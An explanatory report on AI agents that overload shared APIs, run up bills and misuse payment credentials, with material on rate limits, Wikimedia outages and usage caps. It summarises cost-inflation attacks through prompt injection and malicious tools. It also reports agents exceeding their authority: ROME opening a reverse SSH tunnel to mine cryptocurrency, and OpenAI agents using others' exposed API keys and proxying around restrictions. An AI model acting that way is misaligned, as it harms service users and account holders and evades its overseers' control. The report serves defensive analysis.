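# Autonomous agents that exhaust shared APIs and steal payment credentials at scale

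## Agents, API limits and payment credentials

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. For example, an agent can search for a flight, compare fares and buy the ticket, while a chatbot answers questions about flights. Agents do this through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. They often also have access to somebody's money through a payment card or an account that is charged for each request.

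A few agents, or many run by one operator (the person or organisation that starts and directs them), can use so much of a shared API's capacity that the service slows down for other users or refuses their requests. This is called API monopolisation, a term that here refers to capacity rather than market power. Agents can also steal card numbers and billable account keys from many victims at little cost to the operator.

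### One purchase, step by step

In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a user who tells an agent to book a flight to New York next weekend within a budget. The agent queries travel sites and APIs, narrows down the options and completes the booking without further input from the user.

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a web page or make a payment on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. It sends the model the user's request with a list of tools, such as a flight search and a payment form. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool, here the flight search, and fills in the destination, dates and maximum fare. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the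 model, which produces the next call. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something in the outside world. The flight search belongs to the first group and the payment form to the second, and a mistake in a payment costs money.

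The agent usually sends a request to an AI company's API on each turn of the loop. The request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies an account and is often used to bill it. AI companies mostly charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The flight search may need its own key. One sentence from the user can therefore lead to dozens of billed requests to several companies.

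The payment card details may be in the model's context, in a browser profile, or in a separate service that the harness contacts only at checkout. The choice matters because anything the model can read may appear in its output. Kim and colleagues point out that data inside an agent can flow from any input to any output, whereas conventional software restricts that flow through its programming language and access controls.

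### Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

A rate limit caps requests or tokens over a short period, such as a minute, while a quota caps total use over a longer one, such as a day or a month. With a spending cap, the provider refuses further requests once charges reach a set amount. Account holders sometimes confuse this with a spending alert, which sends a message but doesn't stop further charges.

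Rate limits, quotas and spending limits cannot replace one another. An agent that stays within a rate limit of 60 requests a minute can still exhaust a daily quota of 10,000 requests in under three hours. Neither limit determines the bill, since a request that contains a long document can cost hundreds of times as much as a one-line question. A limit may also apply to a whole account rather than to each agent. If twenty agents share one account with one quota, a single busy agent can lock out the other nineteen.

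When an API refuses a request, the client should wait before retrying. If thousands of clients retry at once, they cause a retry storm, a surge of requests that prolongs the failure.

A denial-of-wallet attack aims to run up the victim's bill by triggering large amounts of unwanted computation. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, traces the attack to the pay-per-use pricing of cloud AI services. Its fifteen remedies include rate limits and user quotas but, oddly, no spending cap.

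### What happens when the agent pays

An online card payment has five main parties. The cardholder, or an agent acting for the cardholder, enters the card details at the shop's checkout. The shop passes them to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for many shops. "Processor" here includes gateways and aggregators, which relay or bundle payments. The processor sends a request for approval through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the cardholder the card. The issuing bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds. The money moves later, to the shop's own bank. Because a processor handles card details from many shops, it is a more valuable target than any one shop, and in 2026 agents stole card data from both processors and shops.

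The opening digits of a card number identify the bank that issued the card, and the digits after them identify the account to charge. The final digit is a checksum that catches typing errors but doesn't protect against theft. The issuing bank checks the expiry date against its records, so details copied from an old card usually stop working once the bank has replaced it. The CVV, the short security code on the card, is used to verify online payments. Card-industry rules forbid shops from storing it after the bank has approved a payment, so a buyer who knows the code probably has the card in hand.

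That inference fails when somebody copies the security code during a purchase. A skimmer is malicious software on a checkout page that copies card details, including the CVV, as customers type them. Thieves who hold a batch of stolen cards often turn to card testing, which means making tiny or zero-value transactions to learn which cards still work. An agent can weaken the inference without any theft, since a user who wants it to shop unattended may let it keep the CVV. One remedy is tokenisation, which replaces a card number with a substitute that works only in limited circumstances, for instance at a single shop. These substitutes are also called tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens that language models process.

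### Why an API key is a payment credential

A payment credential is anything that lets its holder charge purchases to someone else. Card details and billable API keys both qualify. The provider of an API checks that the key is valid and the account is within its limits, runs the request and bills the account holder, regardless of who sent it. Usually, the provider doesn't ask for anything like a CVV, and no issuing bank examines each purchase. The key buys computation, which includes the work of more agents.

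*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the keys an agent holds and paid cloud resources among the assets at stake. A key can also stay valid longer than a payment card. In its December 2025 threat taxonomy for agents, OWASP describes a scenario in which an attacker finds a company agent's long-lived API token in badly configured cloud storage. The attacker keeps access to the company's services until someone revokes or replaces the token.

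An agent may refuse to reveal its key and still use it to carry out a stranger's request, a risk that *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) calls agent resource hijacking. Filters that search the agent's output for secrets would miss this, because the key never appears there. Whether a resulting charge is legitimate depends on who set the task, who owns the resource and what the purpose was, and the request alone may show none of this.

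### When a harm becomes systemic

Most stolen cards and overspent budgets hurt one account holder. A harm is systemic if it meets at least one of three tests.

One condition of this test is that many parties depend on the same service. Software teams worldwide keep their code on GitHub, so its August 2026 outage is a case to examine. Many shops similarly depend on the same payment processors.

Many agents also behave alike. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent built on it. A bad update could then cause failures in many places at once. Stein also cites the idea of an "agent bank run", in which financial agents all withdraw money at the same time. Agents with similar training may react more uniformly and much faster than human customers in a panic.

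The remaining test for a systemic harm is whether one harm provides the means for the next, as when attackers use a stolen API key to run agents that look for more keys. Kim and colleagues describe such a chain within a single system, in which an agent reads untrusted content, follows an instruction hidden in it, and then leaks data or uses up resources. For the harm to be systemic, the chain must continue from one victim to another.

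### Three causes

Agents can overload a service or steal payment cards for different reasons. In some cases, they are following the instructions of an operator who intends the harm.

An outsider can also hijack someone else's agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues sort such attackers by their access. An external attacker can only plant material where the agent may find it, such as on a web page. A user-level attacker can write into the agent's input, and an internal attacker can alter its model or memory. Even an external attacker, who has the least access, can drain an agent's resources and run up a bill.

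The harm may also be unintended, as when an agent misreads its goal or keeps repeating a step that can never succeed. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, distinguishes these "intrinsic failures" from those caused by outside manipulation. The distinction is hard for a provider to draw, since it may see only thousands of requests with a valid key. It still affects the choice of remedy, because a spending cap limits the damage from an agent's mistake but does little against an operator who pays with other people's keys.

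### Where security taxonomies put these harms

Several taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 cover both resource exhaustion and credential theft. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ranks risks for agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats in 66 studies into 32 families.

| Taxonomy | Resource exhaustion | Credential theft |
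|---|---|---|
| OWASP, threat taxonomy, December 2025 | Resource overload (T4) | Mainly identity spoofing and agent identity compromise (T9) |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, December 2025 | No entry of its own | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) |
| Kim and colleagues, March 2026 | Resource drain and denial of service (R7) | Private data leakage (R5) |
| *AgentCanary*, June 2026 | Local environment and availability risks | Data and information security risks |
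| Baek and colleagues, September 2026 | Systemic and operational threats | Systemic and operational threats; also interaction threats |

Only Baek and colleagues put API exhaustion and payment credential theft under one heading. Their definition of "systemic" is broader than the three tests above because it covers any threat to the infrastructure, dependencies or oversight that an agent system relies on. It would include an agent that uses up its own company's API quota.

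The entries on exhaustion mostly assume an attacker. In OWASP's "API Quota Depletion" scenario, someone floods an agent with requests that each trigger many calls to outside APIs. The quota runs out, legitimate users are blocked and the owner gets the bill, which makes the attack both a denial of service and a denial of wallet. OWASP adds that agents can start tasks and spawn processes without human oversight, which would produce the same result without an attacker. Such an accident has no obvious place in OWASP's scheme. It fits under resource overload because of its effect, but its cause is closer to misaligned behaviour (T7), which OWASP defines as arising "without direct malicious input".

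These schemes also focus on attacks against agents more than on operators who send agents to attack shops. A partial exception is *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, from the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques. It describes an attacker who has gained access to a victim's agent and uses the agent's tools to search document stores, code repositories and workplace chats for credentials.

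OWASP's separate list of risks for applications built on language models suggests that security professionals now consider exhaustion a more serious risk. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, unbounded consumption rose from tenth in 2025 to sixth in 2026, while sensitive information disclosure remained second. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the rankings reflect expert judgement and do not measure how often attacks happen or what they cost.

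Experiments have not kept up with the lists of threats. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that carried out attacks and released code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups. The most common attacks were prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions), poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Systemic threats were less well represented. They caution that these findings describe the studies they selected, not the whole field.

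### The study of 177,000 agent tools

An agent's abilities depend on its tools. In a March 2026 study, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, counted tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery, then removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model classified the tools, and people checked samples of its classifications.

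Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Six human checkers agreed with the model's payment labels 83% of the time, so the exact count is uncertain, but the rise of more than thirtyfold is large enough to allow for considerable error. Downloads are a looser measure because they count installations, not payments made, and miss the private tools that companies build for themselves.

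Stein also considers structural risks, which are harms from using agents in place of people at large scale, such as agents flooding government websites or emergency lines built for human callers. Stein describes these risks as "mostly theoretical" and not yet materialised. That judgement comes from the study's review of earlier research. The tool counts don't test it, because they measure how many agents could pay or act, not whether their actions had overloaded anything. The judgement also predates the GitHub outage by five months.

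## How a few agents can use up a shared API

Most APIs limit how fast each key can send requests, but an operator using many keys can take most of the capacity without breaking that limit, because the servers have to handle the requests from all keys together.

### The token bucket

Many APIs enforce their rate limits with a token bucket. Here a token is a permit to send one request, not a piece of text or a substitute card number. Each API key has a bucket, which is a counter that holds at most b tokens, where b is the burst size. The bucket starts full. Each request removes one token, and the limiter adds tokens at a refill rate of r per second until the bucket is full. If a request arrives when the bucket is empty, the API refuses it, usually with error code 429, "too many requests".

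A bucket holds at most b tokens and gains at most r per second, so a key can send at most b + rt requests in any period of t seconds. With b = 100 and r = 1, the limit is 100 + 3,600 = 3,700 requests in an hour. Over a day it is 86,500, of which the initial burst contributes only 100.

The burst matters when many keys start together. Fifty full buckets hold 5,000 tokens, and one operator can use them all in the same second. A server that handles 60 requests a second would need 83 seconds to process those requests, even if nobody else sent anything.

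### Fifty keys and twenty users

Suppose an API can serve 60 requests a second. Twenty users each want to send one request a second, and one operator runs 50 agents, each with its own key, that send requests at the same rate. Total demand is 70 requests a second, ten more than the API can serve, even though every key stays within a limit of one per second.

If the provider divides the capacity equally among the 70 keys, each gets about 0.86 requests a second. The operator receives about 43 of the 60, and every user loses one request in seven. If the operator increased its busy keys to 500, it would get almost 58, and the twenty users would share the remaining two or so.

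Max-min fairness protects the users if the provider applies it to customers instead of keys. An allocation is max-min fair when nobody's share can grow without shrinking the share of somebody who has the same amount or less. To find it, the provider raises every customer's share at the same rate, stopping each one when it meets that customer's demand, until the capacity runs out. In the example, when each of the 21 customers has one request a second, the twenty users have all they asked for. The remaining 39 requests a second go to the operator, who ends up with 40 of the 50 requested.

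This works only if the provider can tell that the 50 keys have one owner. If the operator registers each key under a different name, the provider sees 70 customers and the max-min rule gives each of them 0.86 requests a second, as before. But the provider can miss some false names without harming users, because each customer can have at least one request a second as long as the provider counts no more than 60 in total. The operator must pass as more than 40 customers before any user loses out, so making accounts hard to create helps even if some false ones get through.

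### Evading limits with many accounts

Operators have several ways to make their traffic look as if it comes from many users. *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026), by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, describes how websites tightened their limits on individual sources and crawler operators responded by renting "residential proxies", which relay traffic through ordinary people's home and mobile connections. These networks can span hundreds of millions of addresses, and a site that blocks them risks blocking the residents too. Agents can also use someone else's identity. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents apparently built by OpenAI picked up other people's exposed API keys and used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site.

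Ticket sellers have dealt with this problem for much longer. They cap the number of tickets per customer, and brokers get around the cap with bots and multiple accounts. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits people from circumventing a seller's security measures or purchase limits for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also prohibits people from selling tickets they knew, or should have known, were obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the law.

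The law has rarely been enforced. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed, against three New York brokers. The settlements set penalties of $31 million, but the brokers paid only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had used thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in a little over a year. The company allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts for one Taylor Swift concert that had a limit of six per customer. That averages fewer than six per account, so checking each account separately could have missed the scheme, much as a limit on each key misses the 50 agents.

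A month later the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed the limits and profited from the resales. API providers have a similar conflict of interest, because a company that charges per request earns the most from its heaviest users.

The BOTS Act covers event tickets, not APIs or appointments. In Britain, resellers have used bots to book driving tests and sell the slots to learners. In November 2025, the government announced that learners would have to book their own tests. This targets resale directly, but a similar rule would be less useful for an API, because an operator that takes too much capacity generally wants it for its own agents.

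### What a count of requests misses

Providers can offer generous limits because most human customers are idle most of the time. An API that serves 60 requests a second can give a thousand people a limit of one per second each, as long as few of them use it at once. Sixty agents running day and night at the permitted rate would use all of that API's capacity, leaving none for the other 940 customers.

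Agents also work in bursts and may spread their requests over several endpoints, which are addresses within an API that each perform one function, such as search or upload. If ten endpoints each have a separate limit of one request a second, a single agent can send ten requests a second, all of which may reach the same database.

Requests vary even more in size than in timing. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling for AI agents, one session with a coding agent may use between 50,000 and 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls. Each call depends on the answer to the previous one, and an agent typically can't recover if a call fails partway through the session. By then it has used tokens and changed files, and a restart throws away the context it had built up, so refusing a request can waste more capacity than it saves.

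Wikimedia found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views on its sites but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. By those figures, a bot's page view produced more than three times as much resource-intensive traffic as a human's. The difference comes from caching. According to slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, people mostly read popular pages, which nearby servers keep copies of, while crawlers visit every address they can find. Requests for obscure pages are more likely to travel on to a main data centre, where they take more resources to answer.

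### Remedies and the people they disadvantage

Providers can measure use differently, change who goes first or charge more. Each choice puts some legitimate users at a disadvantage.

| Remedy | How it works | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Token- or cost-weighted limits | An expensive request takes more from the bucket than a cheap one | People who send a few very long requests |
| Long-period quotas | The provider caps the total per day, week or month | Steady heavy users, and anyone with one unusually busy week |
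| Limits per task | A job stops after a set number of calls or tokens | People whose jobs really are long |
| Priority classes | Interactive requests go ahead of background work | Background jobs, including those with a deadline |
| Pricing | Customers pay for each unit, or pay more at busy times | Students, volunteers and others with little money |
| Reserved capacity | Some customers pay in advance for a guaranteed share | Everyone else, especially when the reserved share stands idle |

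Cost-weighted limits deal most directly with unequal requests, but they're awkward to run because a provider doesn't know how long a model's answer will be until it's written. The provider can deduct the maximum from the customer's allowance at the start and refund the difference, though this may make a customer wait for capacity that nobody is using. An operator can get around per-task limits by splitting one large job into many small ones. Pricing discourages most customers from heavy use, but not those using stolen keys.

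Operators can also restrain their own agents. *HiveMind* borrows from the way operating systems stop one program from taking all of a computer's memory or processor time, and from the rules that prevent congestion on the internet. Under one of these internet rules, a sender raises its rate in small steps until it detects signs of congestion, then cuts it by a large fraction. If every operator did this, they would settle on a rate the server can handle. An operator that ignored the rule would gain at the expense of those that followed it, so the provider still needs its own limits.

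### Usage limits at AI companies

AI companies sold many early coding agents for a flat monthly fee, which gave customers little reason to limit their use. In June 2025 Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, changed its $20 plan to limit heavy use, and its competitor Replit made similar changes.

Anthropic followed in July with weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which it estimated would affect less than 5% of them. Its announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, said that some people were running its coding agent, Claude Code, "continuously in the background, 24/7", and that one customer on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". These complaints were about cost, but VentureBeat quotes an email that also raised capacity, describing constant background use as "impacting system capacity for all". The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for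 Claude subscribers starting August* adds account sharing to the reasons. Sharing puts many people behind one account, the reverse of the case with the 50 keys.

The new weekly limits came on top of an existing five-hour limit. Anthropic told VentureBeat that most subscribers on its largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model at the time. A week has 168 hours, so even the new limits allowed subscribers to run several agents at once.

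Since then, the limits have changed with demand and the supply of computing power. In March 2026 Anthropic made five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. In a statement quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*, it said about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, and advised people with token-heavy background jobs to run them at quieter times. In May it ended the peak-hour reduction for its Pro and Max plans and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits. According to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic удвоила лимиты Claude Code для Pro, Max, Team и Enterprise*, a deal with SpaceX for a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips made this possible. This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power, as well as the cost of heavy users, had kept the limits down.

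The relief was brief, and in July Anthropic acknowledged that demand for its new model, Claude Fable 5, had been hard to manage. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that the company let subscribers on those plans use the model for only half of their normal limits and moved Pro customers to API prices after a one-time $100 credit. In August it announced a permanent 25% rise in Claude Code's standard weekly limits, but a temporary 50% increase was already in force, so the change amounted to a 17% cut. Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the announcement several times before concluding that it was bad news.

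In the latest change, at the end of October, Anthropic lifted the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan but kept the weekly limits, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Verified customers can now work in longer bursts, but the weekly limits still restrict agents that run continuously.

### Crawlers and the Wikidata outage

Public websites can't fall back on subscriptions because they serve anyone, including AI crawlers, which collect web pages to train models or answer questions. Many crawlers are simple scripts with no model directing them, but they strain a server the same way agents do. According to the Wikimedia slides, the foundation's bandwidth had grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. By March 2026 the foundation was blocking or throttling about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions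 a day, and had started introducing rate limits across its APIs. Bots get higher limits if their owners identify themselves more reliably, and companies that want data in bulk are supposed to use a separate service, Wikimedia Enterprise.

Smaller hosts are less able to adapt. Traffic to museum-digital, a platform for museum collections, rose from 10–30 requests a second to 500–700 within about a year (museum-digital, 2025). museum-digital lists scrapers, programs that copy data from websites in bulk, as one of two causes of its least stable week in about four years.

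From 7 to 11 May 2026, automated traffic overwhelmed the Wikidata Query Service, a public API for searching Wikimedia's free database of facts. At the peak, half of outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Aggressive scrapers had overloaded the database, according to the engineers' log in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). The service's token-bucket limiter then made matters worse by throttling the program that feeds new facts into the search index, because nobody had exempted that program from the limit. Some servers were soon returning data more than 20 hours old, and the delay triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata itself.

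On the Friday, the engineers imposed rate limits based on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. The outage continued through the weekend because one scraper had not appeared in the sample. Such a sample could more easily miss a client that sends fewer queries, even if each one takes more computation. The engineers found the scraper on Monday in the query service's own logs, and timeouts returned to normal once they had restricted it. Their earlier limits had also affected legitimate users. In January, an emergency block on the same service had shut out someone whose program made only two requests an hour.

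Five months after the outage, Wikimedia announced that OpenAI's agents had sent millions of requests to its public APIs. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of these went to the query service and "may have contributed" to the May outage. The link is uncertain because the engineers blamed scrapers without naming OpenAI, and Wikimedia hasn't said whether the scraper that escaped the sample was one of OpenAI's agents. By 26 September, according to Novaknown, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", which includes cases where agents made a service less available. OpenAI told Metz, Stone and Bleiberg (*OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*) that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research tasks.

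As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a case of autonomous agents deliberately monopolising an API. The Wikimedia case probably comes closest, but the foundation reported nothing to suggest that the agents were trying to keep others out. Some did try to use its tools as proxies for fetching data from other websites, apparently to get around restrictions elsewhere. The load on the query service better fits a risk described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025). The paper's risk framework lists agents overwhelming a database with "poor, inefficient, or repeated queries" as an agent failure that needs no attacker.

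### Experiments with shared resources

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known test of whether groups of agents overuse a common resource without being told to. In its fishing version, several language-model agents share a lake. Each month they decide how much to catch, then discuss the results. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. Five agents who start with a full lake can each take ten tonnes a month indefinitely. If they each take 15 in the first month, 25 tonnes remain and grow to 50, so taking ten each the next month empties the lake. A run lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the stock collapses.

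According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. Those models are more than two years old, so their failure rate is a poor guide to current agents.

Newer experiments have looked for other causes of overuse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies groups that share an energy supply and calculates what a central planner could have achieved, to separate poor coordination from scarcity. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. They readily drafted rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those rules down. The agents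 understood the problem well enough to write a solution, so better reasoning alone may not prevent overuse.

A fishery is an imperfect model of an API because fish caught today can't breed, whereas an API that is full one second can usually serve just as many requests the next. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a closer analogy. Five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice request computing power from one server. Each request makes sense for the agent that sends it, but together the requests can exceed the server's capacity and leave the whole group worse off.

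Agents can also underuse shared services. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups that could choose between two services after one had recovered from reduced capacity. In most of the conditions that tested exploration, the groups completed only about two of eight possible jobs, almost all at the service that had not changed. In one condition, groups running the model Haiku instead crowded onto the recovered service, left the other unused in 11 of 12 trials and finished about six jobs. Groups running another model, Luna, used both services in every trial and averaged 7.5 jobs.

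## Agents that overspend by accident or under attack

An agent can run up a large bill without exceeding any rate limit, because each step of a long task usually costs more than the one before.

### Why long tasks cost more per step

Because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model on every call, the customer pays for earlier material again each time. Suppose each step adds c tokens. The first call sends c tokens, the second 2c and the nth nc, so a task of n steps sends this many input tokens in total:

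c + 2c + … + nc = c·n(n+1)/2

If each step adds c = 2,000 tokens, a 50-step task sends 2.55 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. A 100-step task sends 10.1 million. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, doubling the number of steps raises the input cost from $7.65 to $30.30. The harness also sends its instructions and tool list with every call, which adds a fixed number of tokens per step.

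Caching lowers the bill because many providers discount text they have recently processed. On Amazon's Bedrock service, cached input costs a tenth of the usual rate, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. With that discount, the 50-step task costs $1.04, with its 100,000 new tokens billed at full price and the other 2.45 million at a tenth. The 100-step task costs $3.57. Caching therefore cuts the cost of both tasks by more than 85%, but doubling the steps still more than triples the bill. The discount also depends on the earlier text staying the same, because after a change near the beginning the provider has to process everything that follows again.

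### Accidental overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents going over budget. Khan, an independent researcher, searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "cost", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. The 110 also include requests for budget features and missing safeguards that developers had acknowledged. A second person classified the reports independently and agreed with the first about 89% of the time. The catalogue shows that the problem recurs in unrelated software, but it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because Khan chose projects partly for their users' complaints about costs.

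Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. Typically, the agent keeps repeating a failed call and pays for each attempt. Another 22 entries concerned costs that users couldn't see properly, 13 concerned runaway growth of the context, and 11 involved agents that delegated work to other agents. In 12 entries, the main problem was that the software had no working budget limit. These counts are rough because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Some causes are easy to overlook. A single image, converted to text, overflowed the context 31 times over, and a component that monitored an agent used up to two million tokens in one call.

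The reported losses are modest. The largest was about $2,150, and one user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days. Developers often fixed a bug within a day or two of hearing about it, but only after someone had lost money. Khan found no case in which a safeguard prevented a loss, though a search for overruns would be unlikely to find such a case.

Companies can lose much more. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Amazon engineers had described "catastrophically expensive" mistakes at a meeting. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* attributes these partly to a lack of spending controls. In the worst case, Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that used Claude to match author records to product listings. The job ran 860% over budget, went unnoticed for five months, and failed. The Next Web points out that a badly configured AI job can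 keep running up charges until someone reads the bill, whereas a faulty conventional program often crashes. The Amazon job may not have involved an agent, since a simple program could have called the model once for each record. Amazon said that a few isolated examples didn't reflect how its teams work, and its engineers are building automatic spending limits.

Automatic renewal can also remove a spending limit, because prepaid credit caps spending only if it can run out. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Fortune (2026) that he checked his usage and found that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost $1,000. The charge had gone automatically to a card set to renew in $1,000 increments.

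The "$1.6 million weekend" story is much weaker evidence. Its earliest traceable source is Fuze's *The $1.6M Weekend* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software to prevent such overruns. A contract-review agent gets stuck in a loop on a Friday and calls a legal-document API 4,847 times, at $330 a call, before Monday morning. Fuze names no customer and provides no invoice or log. It also says the agent avoided a 50-iteration limit by varying its queries, which is odd because such a limit normally counts steps regardless of their content. The story is best treated as marketing, but it does illustrate a real gap in token budgets, which don't count API fees. Those fees come to $1,599,510, while the 2.3 million model tokens in the story would have cost less than $25 at GPT-4o's list prices.

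### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Agents can also spend resources on something unrelated to their task. The clearest documented case is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba-affiliated researchers about training an agent model called ROME. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. The agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an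 outgoing connection that lets an outside computer in, and had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs) reserved for training. None of the prompts had asked for tunnels or mining, and the tasks didn't require them.

Two separate sets of records support this account, so a simple misreading of the logs is less likely. But the account omits how much computing power or money was lost and leaves the agent's behaviour largely unexplained. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of training, meaning they were a means to some other end, but doesn't show what the mining achieved for the agent. A spending cap might have missed the diversion because the team had already set aside the GPUs.

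A list of permitted network destinations would have helped only partly. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that such a list could have flagged the tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records destinations. It would have missed a tunnel opened inside a shell command, or mining done outside a recorded tool.

### Attacks through malicious tools

An attacker who controls a tool that the victim's agent already uses can make the agent overspend. The tool returns a plausible result with a lot of extra text and a reason to call it again. The harness keeps that text in the context, so the victim pays for it on every later model call. The attacker doesn't need to steal the victim's API key.

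Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested this on six models, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen 3. They took ordinary tools from two standard benchmarks and changed only the text that the agent reads, using an automated search to find the wording that made it write the most. The tools still eventually returned the right data. Across 464 queries in a simulator, the average output was between 87 and 1,298 tokens before the changes, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 57,000 and 90,000 afterward. The increases ranged from about 65-fold to 658-fold. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines, so a denial-of-wallet attack on one user could slow the service for others.

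In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) attacked a complete installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, instead of a simulator. They used a malicious "skill", a package of instructions and code that users can install to extend the assistant, and tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the companies' commercial services. Input rose 2.7- to 16.4-fold. At list prices, the heaviest version of the attack raised the cost of a request from about 2 cents to 29 cents with Gemini, and from 19 cents to $1.01 with Claude. These are upper estimates because most of the input was cached and the figures leave out the discount for cached input. An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, found a six- to sevenfold increase in tokens.

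*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest multiplier, 14,293, in a study of 243 sessions with six families of models. Some of the malicious tools sent large results from the start, while others began with small ones or adjusted the size to stay below a suspected limit. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless session. The average attack cost $0.82 among the 69 sessions for which the researchers could calculate a price.

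### Why the multipliers differ

The three studies measure different things:

| Study | What the multiplier compares | Multiplier | Highest cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens with and without the attack | 65 to 658 | Not priced |
| Dong and Lu | Total input under attack and in a normal request | 2.7 to 16.4 | $1.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total input in a session and in its first call | Up to 14,293 | $3.40 |

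These ratios depend more on the starting point than on the size of the attack. The figure of 658 comes from a model that normally wrote only 87 tokens per query. The 14,293 comes from sessions that began with a prompt of two to ten tokens, and even a harmless session that started that way would produce a high ratio if it ran long enough. OpenClaw, by contrast, sends long instructions and skill descriptions with every call, so a normal request already used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens.

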